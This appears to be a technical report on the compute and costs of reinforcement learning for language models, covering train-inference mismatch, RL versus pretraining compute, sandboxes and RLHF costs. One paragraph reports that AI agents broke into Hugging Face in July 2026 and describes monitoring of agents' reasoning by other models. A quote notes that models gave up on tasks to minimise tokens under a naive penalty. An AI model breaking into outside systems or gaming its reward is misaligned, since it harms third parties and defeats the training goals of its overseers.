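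The first systems to make the generation and training programs calculate exactly the same probabilities were slow. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, a run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model took 2.4 times as long with exact agreement as without it. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the same project had achieved exact agreement on DeepSeek-V4-Flash with an 8.7 percent loss of generation throughput. Zhang and colleagues achieved it on 64 of Google's TPU chips. To find the source of an error, they compare three calculations of the same probabilities: the generation program's as it produces each token, the generation program's when it reads the finished text, and the training program's when it reads that text.

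UniMatch does not need to add partial results in a fixed order. Where possible, each GPU calculates complete results, so there are no partial sums to add. Elsewhere, the system converts partial results to integers, which give the same total in any order. The two programs' results matched for all 16.6 billion tokens of the 300-step run. The training program's peak memory use was 21 to 34 percent higher, and any new type of layer that adds partial results requires new kernels in both programs.

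| Remedy | What remains of the mismatch | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| TIS | All of it, with a partial correction | 15–21% more time per step |
| GSPO | All of it, averaged over each answer | Almost none |
| Score centring | All of it, but without drift | Under 1% |
| Routing replay, TIS, masking and score centring together | 27–56% | 35–47% more time per step |
| FP16 in both programs | A small part | Narrower range of values |
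| VeXact | None | 7.3–10.9 times the step time |
| Fixed-order kernels for DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 8.7% less generation throughput |
| UniMatch | None | Up to 4% more time per step |

The step-time percentages come from Zhu and colleagues' tests, and some depend on the software. Their version of TIS needed an extra pass through the training program. Marek and Ryabinin made one update per batch, so they could get the probabilities from the ordinary training pass. VeXact was so slow partly because it could not split one model across several GPUs for generation.

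Exact agreement between the generation and training software can also make asynchronous training safer. Shen and colleagues found that uncapped importance weights correct well for staleness once the mismatch is gone, because staleness changes the probabilities smoothly while rounding errors fluctuate. Their method trained stably for 20,000 updates and also learned from answers 64 updates old. It ran up to 2.4 times as fast as synchronous training with the same kernels, a gain that far outweighs the slowdown from the kernels.

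### Shorter answers in RLHF

All the experiments above used automatically checked rewards, and the worst collapses involved long reasoning or many turns of tool use. RLHF answers are often only a few hundred tokens long. If the errors are as small as in the first table, a 500-token answer keeps 95 percent of its value even with the exact correction.

Two runs on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base suggest that training is less stable with longer answers. The run with answers of up to 20,480 tokens collapsed after about 220 steps. The uncorrected run with 8-bit generation was stable for 800 steps despite its lower precision, and Aghajohari and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens when they repeated that setup. The runs also differed in data, batch size and optimiser, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

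Drift could still affect RLHF, because it accumulates over updates as well as over tokens. It also grows with the average reward. Adding ten points to every score is harmless when training the reward model, but it would greatly increase the drift in a policy trained on the raw scores. In Marek and Ryabinin's tests, runs with only positive rewards were the least stable, and subtracting the group average made them more stable. PPO's critic may work better than subtracting the group average, since a perfectly accurate critic would cancel the drift at every token.

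For RLHF with short answers, a developer can reasonably use fast generation, subtract an average from the rewards, add score centring because it takes almost no extra compute, and monitor the mismatch between the generation and training software. Making the two agree exactly makes more sense when the same run also trains long reasoning or tool use, where a collapse can waste hundreds of steps.

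## Growth of RL compute and its running costs, 2025–2026

Reinforcement learning (RL) for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, took about a twentieth as many GPU-hours as pretraining. By late 2026, Reflection's Beam and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small had each used more GPU-hours for RL than for pretraining. Both developers focused on coding and tool use, with rewards from tests or AI graders. Training on human preferences still needs far less compute.

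### RL against pretraining

Lambert compares the two stages for all three models by multiplying the number of GPUs by the time they ran. The last column of the table adds a rough conversion to FLOP.

| Model | Pretraining (GPU-hours) | RL (GPU-hours) | RL ÷ pretraining, GPU-hours | RL ÷ pretraining, estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | 0.05 | 0.03 |
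| Beam, October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | 7.1 million | Over 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | About 0.11 million | 0.44 million | About 4 | 2 |

DeepSeek used H800s and Reflection used Nvidia's much newer GB300s, so the ratios are more comparable than the hours. The Inkling ratio is partly a guess. Inkling's developer said that pretraining took under three days but not how many GPUs it used, so Lambert assumed about 1,500. If pretraining used the same 2,048 GPUs as the nine-day RL run, the ratio would be just over 3. RL would still have used more compute than pretraining unless pretraining used more than 6,000 GPUs.

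The last column halves each ratio, following Epoch AI's midpoints, because GPUs do less arithmetic per hour when they generate text. At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Beam's RL could have used between a quarter and 2.3 times the FLOP of its pretraining.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, may have passed the same point earlier. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing agency's article, reports that Cursor used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model.

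### Compute across a whole company

Post-training and RL rise from 5 percent of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in the first quarter of 2024 to a projected 55 percent in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to a SemiAnalysis chart that Lambert reproduces from the news site OfficeChai. Pretraining falls from 67 to 7 percent over the same period. The figures for the later quarters are estimates.

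Pretraining compute could still have grown even as its share fell this much. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and OpenAI's spending has tripled each year. If the two companies' combined compute also tripled each year, it grew about 20-fold over the period the chart covers. Pretraining compute would then have doubled, and compute for post-training and RL would have grown more than 200-fold.

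A company's overall share of compute used for RL also includes experiments and models that are never released. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of released models. A company could therefore use over half its compute for RL even if none of its models had that split.

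In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that training most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and often far less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). He later confirmed that this includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

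The limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is high. At Epoch AI's midpoints, reaching it would take 110 million H800 GPU-hours if all the compute went to pretraining and about 220 million if it all went to RL. A model that used a tenth of that compute would still have needed at least 11 million GPU-hours.

### The return on more RL

*ScaleRL*, a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues, describes how a model's performance changes with RL compute. It rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off at a ceiling. One way to write such a curve is

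R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the compute spent on RL, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. Suppose a model starts at 30 percent with a ceiling of 60 percent, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. It reaches 45 percent after 10,000 GPU-hours, 57 percent after 100,000 and just under 60 percent after a million. The last 900,000 GPU-hours add less than 3 points.

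A developer would like to know the ceiling before paying for the run. But Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, note that the curve flattens only after very long training, so shorter runs cannot show reliably where the ceiling is. They used a simpler formula for the part of the curve that is still rising:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(C/C_ref)

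Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text before any fine-tuning. The function f gives the score at a fixed reference amount of RL compute, C_ref, and g is the number of points added by each tenfold increase in RL compute. If g is 8, going from 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours adds 8 points, and going from 100,000 to 1 million adds another 8. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as describing the same logarithmic pattern in RL.

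Shen and colleagues fitted their formula to chess because repeating both stages many times with large language models would cost too much. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, and fine-tuned them on lines of possible moves, which served as written reasoning. They then trained the models on puzzles with GRPO. A model received a reward of 1 if it played every move of the solution correctly and 0 otherwise.

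Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models pretrained on more games improved faster during RL. With a small compute budget, extra pretraining was a better use of compute than extra RL. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5 to 32 percent of total FLOP for the model with 20 million parameters.

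Those percentages don't transfer directly to a model like Beam, because the fitted budgets ended at 10²¹ FLOP and all the rewards came from checkable puzzles. Shen and colleagues tested the pattern on mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model and again found that longer pretraining led to higher scores and faster improvement under RL, but they did not work out the best split of compute for mathematics.

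RL consistently raised the chance that a chess model would solve a puzzle on its first attempt, but for larger models it barely changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed. More pretraining was often a better way to raise the 16-attempt success rate. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the model had almost never produced before, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

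Predictions of this kind are still at an early stage. *ScaleRL* and the chess study fit curves to one kind of training at a time. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) successfully predicted the results of training runs with up to 100 times as much compute, but only in two video games. It describes RL as still lacking a general principle for predictable scaling.

Figures from the leading companies suggest that RL can produce large gains. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage. Kaplan compared models on the company's internal index of capability tests. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).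 OpenAI's o3 scored 149, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite having a lower loss. RL may not account for all of these differences, because the tests used different settings for different models and developers change more than RL between releases.

More RL compute does not guarantee a better model than a rival's. *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam* (2026) reports that Beam's scores kept rising as its RL compute grew. In Reflection's own comparison, however, Beam trailed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model of similar size, on seven of nine tests. According to FutureSearch, Beam scored 18 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests. Inkling 2 Small, with a sixteenth of Beam's GPU-hours for RL, scored 31, according to Thinking Machines Lab.

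Part of Beam's RL compute went into making it cheaper to use, an improvement that a general index of ability would not reflect. Reflection penalised the model for unnecessary tokens. Its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, that a model with a naive penalty "will just learn to not solve the task", since giving up uses the fewest tokens. Reflection used a very large amount of RL to teach the model to be brief and still finish the work.

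### Sandboxes, long rollouts and monitoring

Beam's RL run produced more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. Marshall reports that Reflection started about 1.3 billion sandboxes, including those for evaluations and experiments. At the peak, the sandboxes used 883,006 virtual CPUs in 23 clusters on Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, or 84 for every GPU in the RL run.

These machines can cost nearly as much as the GPUs. The fleet would have cost about $26,000 an hour at its peak, assuming 3 cents per virtual CPU per hour. At the prices estimated below, 10,500 GPUs would have cost roughly $24,000 to $36,000 an hour. The fleet's average hourly cost was presumably lower, because the number of open sandboxes rises and falls with active rollouts.

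The need for sandboxes depends on the task. Lambert gives Microsoft AI's full breakdown of rollout times.

| Task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
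| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

A competitive-programming rollout takes a single turn, so nearly all of its 34 minutes is probably reasoning. A software-engineering rollout has a turn about every 22 seconds and, unlike an ordinary chat answer, needs a sandbox that stays open throughout. A thousand of these rollouts occupy sandboxes for a total of about 1,550 hours.

Sandboxes also add ways for a run to fail. Chen and colleagues traced many of their failed runs to the sandbox service, often late in training. Some sandboxes ran out of memory or disk space, and others stayed open by mistake and used up the account's quota. In one case the account ran out of credit. A model can also break its own sandbox, for example by creating a million files.

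RL tasks also cost money. According to 许, in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, SemiAnalysis analysts expected the leading laboratories' data budgets to exceed $10 billion in 2026 and put the price of a single high-quality software-engineering task above $10,000. Developers also have to check the tasks they buy or build. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

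Monitoring became a larger expense after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now has other models read its agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. Lambert reports OpenAI's estimate that this requires extra compute equal to about 20 percent of the inference being monitored. If generation takes 80 percent of a run's GPU-hours and the developer monitors all of it, monitoring adds 16 percent to the total, or about 1.1 million GPU-hours for a run the size of Beam's. Graders also add to the cost of every rollout, and so do longer contexts, whose key-value caches leave room for fewer answers on each GPU.

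### From GPU-hours to dollars

Dylan Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, puts the base cost of compute at about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, which is most naturally read as an annual figure. If a GB300 and its supporting equipment draw about 2 kilowatts, Beam's 10,500 GPUs needed 21 megawatts. Four weeks would then cost

21 × (28/365) × $10–15 million = $16–24 million

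or $2.28 to $3.42 per GPU-hour. Spread over 100 million rollouts, that is 16 to 24 cents each. For H800s, the CadenceRL researchers listed a price of $2.00 an hour. The table applies these prices to four RL runs, including one of the small chess models. The chess run used H200s, a newer chip than the H800, so its real price may be somewhat higher.

| RL run | GPU-hours | Price per GPU-hour | Cost |
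|---|---|---|---|
| Beam (501 billion parameters) | 7.1 million | $2.28–3.42 | $16–24 million |
| Inkling 2 Small (594 billion) | 0.44 million | $2.28–3.42, if on similar chips | $1.0–1.5 million |
| DeepSeek R1 (671 billion) | 0.14 million | $2.00 | $280,000 |
| Chess model (50 million), 2,000 steps | 160 | $2.00 | $320 |

All four costs exclude failed runs, experiments, sandboxes and staff, so a company's actual bill can be far larger. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection agreed to pay SpaceXAI $150 million a month for GB300s and other hardware from July 2026. Four weeks of payments come to nearly $140 million, about six to nine times the estimate for Beam's RL run. The contract also covers Reflection's other uses of the machines, but the gap is similar to the one Epoch AI found between OpenAI's final runs and its total research compute.

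### Adapters and hosted training

A small team can avoid much of the memory cost by training a low-rank adapter instead of the whole model. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts a small addition to each weight matrix W:

new W = W + B × A

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B is 4,096 × 32 and A is 32 × 4,096, so together they contain 262,144 numbers, or 1.6 percent as many as W.

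For a 7-billion-parameter policy with adapters of this relative size throughout, the frozen weights take 14 GB and the adapter's training state takes a little under 2 GB. Training every parameter would take 112 GB. Switching the adapter off gives the reference model without using more memory, and a second adapter can turn the same weights into a reward model. GRPO with the policy, reference and reward models then fits in about 16 GB instead of 140 GB, before counting caches and temporary data.

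Adapters save much less time than memory, because generation still reads all the policy's weights for every token. An update takes about 4N operations per token instead of 6N, because it no longer computes gradients for the frozen weights. For GRPO with a reward model and a reference model, that reduces the total only from 12N to 10N.

Hosted services let a team rent the rest of the system. Thinking Machines Lab's service, Tinker, offers fine-tuning of Inkling 2 Small, whose weights alone would fill fifteen 80 GB GPUs at 2 bytes per parameter. Such a service can keep one copy of a large model in memory, attach a different adapter for each customer, and combine several customers' requests into larger batches so that each read of the weights produces more tokens. Chen and colleagues compared Tinker's prices with the cost of running RL themselves and found Tinker more cost-efficient.

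Customers who rent training do not have to operate a cluster, but they still need prompts and a reward. For RLHF, the reward usually comes from preference pairs or a reward model that someone else has trained.

### The cost of the human-feedback part

None of the published compute totals separate RL on human preferences from RL on automatic checks. Kaplan says models learn through RL to be helpful, honest and harmless, as well as to solve science problems and write code. Thinking Machines Lab did its RL in one large run. A developer can mix preference prompts into such a run, and outsiders then see only the combined GPU-hours.

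Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling 2 Small on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, and Lambert describes current practice as RL on tool-using tasks across about a million environments. In Microsoft AI's data, the median software-engineering rollout takes as long as 46 instruction-following rollouts. At that ratio, if rollouts were split evenly between the two, instruction following would account for only about 2 percent of total rollout time.

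Preference training on its own remains cheap in GPU time. Take a policy that uses 23 billion parameters per token, as Beam does, and train it with GRPO on a million prompts, with four answers of 500 tokens to each. The reward model and reference model are the same size as the policy. At 12N operations per token, the arithmetic comes to

12 × 23 billion × 2 billion tokens = 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

or about 1,200 H800 GPU-hours at Epoch AI's midpoint for RL, which would cost $2,400. A model with 501 billion parameters in total would probably run less efficiently, since every copy has to be spread over many GPUs. Even if it took ten times as long, the cost would be $24,000, around a thousandth of the estimate for Beam's RL run.

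Older runs would also be cheap at current prices. Based on the earlier breakdown of its compute, the PPO stage of the largest InstructGPT model would take about 6,700 H800 GPU-hours, or $13,000. Training OpenAI's summarisation policy took 7,680 GPU-hours on older chips, which would cost about $15,000 at the same hourly price.

Human labels cost much more than the GPU time. A million comparisons, roughly what Meta collected for Llama 2, would cost $690,000 at the minimum-wage rate of 69 cents each, or $9.5 million at the specialist rate of $9.50. AI labels can reduce this to about the cost of the GPU time.

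### Whether open research can keep up

In a November 2026 talk, Lambert argued that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs. He compared this to pretraining in early 2023 and called it solvable, but only with a lot of funding and commitment. The largest runs now use more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks.

Competition for machines may make the problem worse. Patel estimates that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 is for OpenAI and Anthropic, and expects their share to rise. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million in revenue per megawatt, several times the base cost, so it can pay more for machines than a university can. Epoch AI explains that, besides money for GPUs, scaling up post-training takes many experiments, especially on large new models, and high-quality data that developers need time to design and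 collect.

Some recent releases point toward lower costs. Reflection published Beam's weights and post-training recipes (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*), so others can build on the result of the $16–24 million run without repeating it. Inkling 2 Small scored higher than Beam with an RL stage that probably cost $1.5 million or less. Arcee AI, a much smaller company, pretrained a 400-billion-parameter model on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 33 days. The Decoder reports that the project cost about $20 million, roughly half of all the venture capital Arcee had raised.

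These examples weaken the claim for companies more than for universities. Even $1.5 million covers only the last run, and Lambert estimates that developing a recipe easily takes 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs. That would put a recipe like Inkling's at $10 million to $150 million. Academic groups can still study RL with small models, as in the chess experiments, which cost a few hundred dollars per run, but they then have to show that their findings hold at a larger scale.

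Preference training is the part of post-training that open research groups can most easily afford. A group can train an adapter on open weights for a few thousand dollars of GPU time. Groups would find it much harder to study how human feedback affects a model when the same run also trains it to write software, because they would have to do the large run both with and without the preference data.
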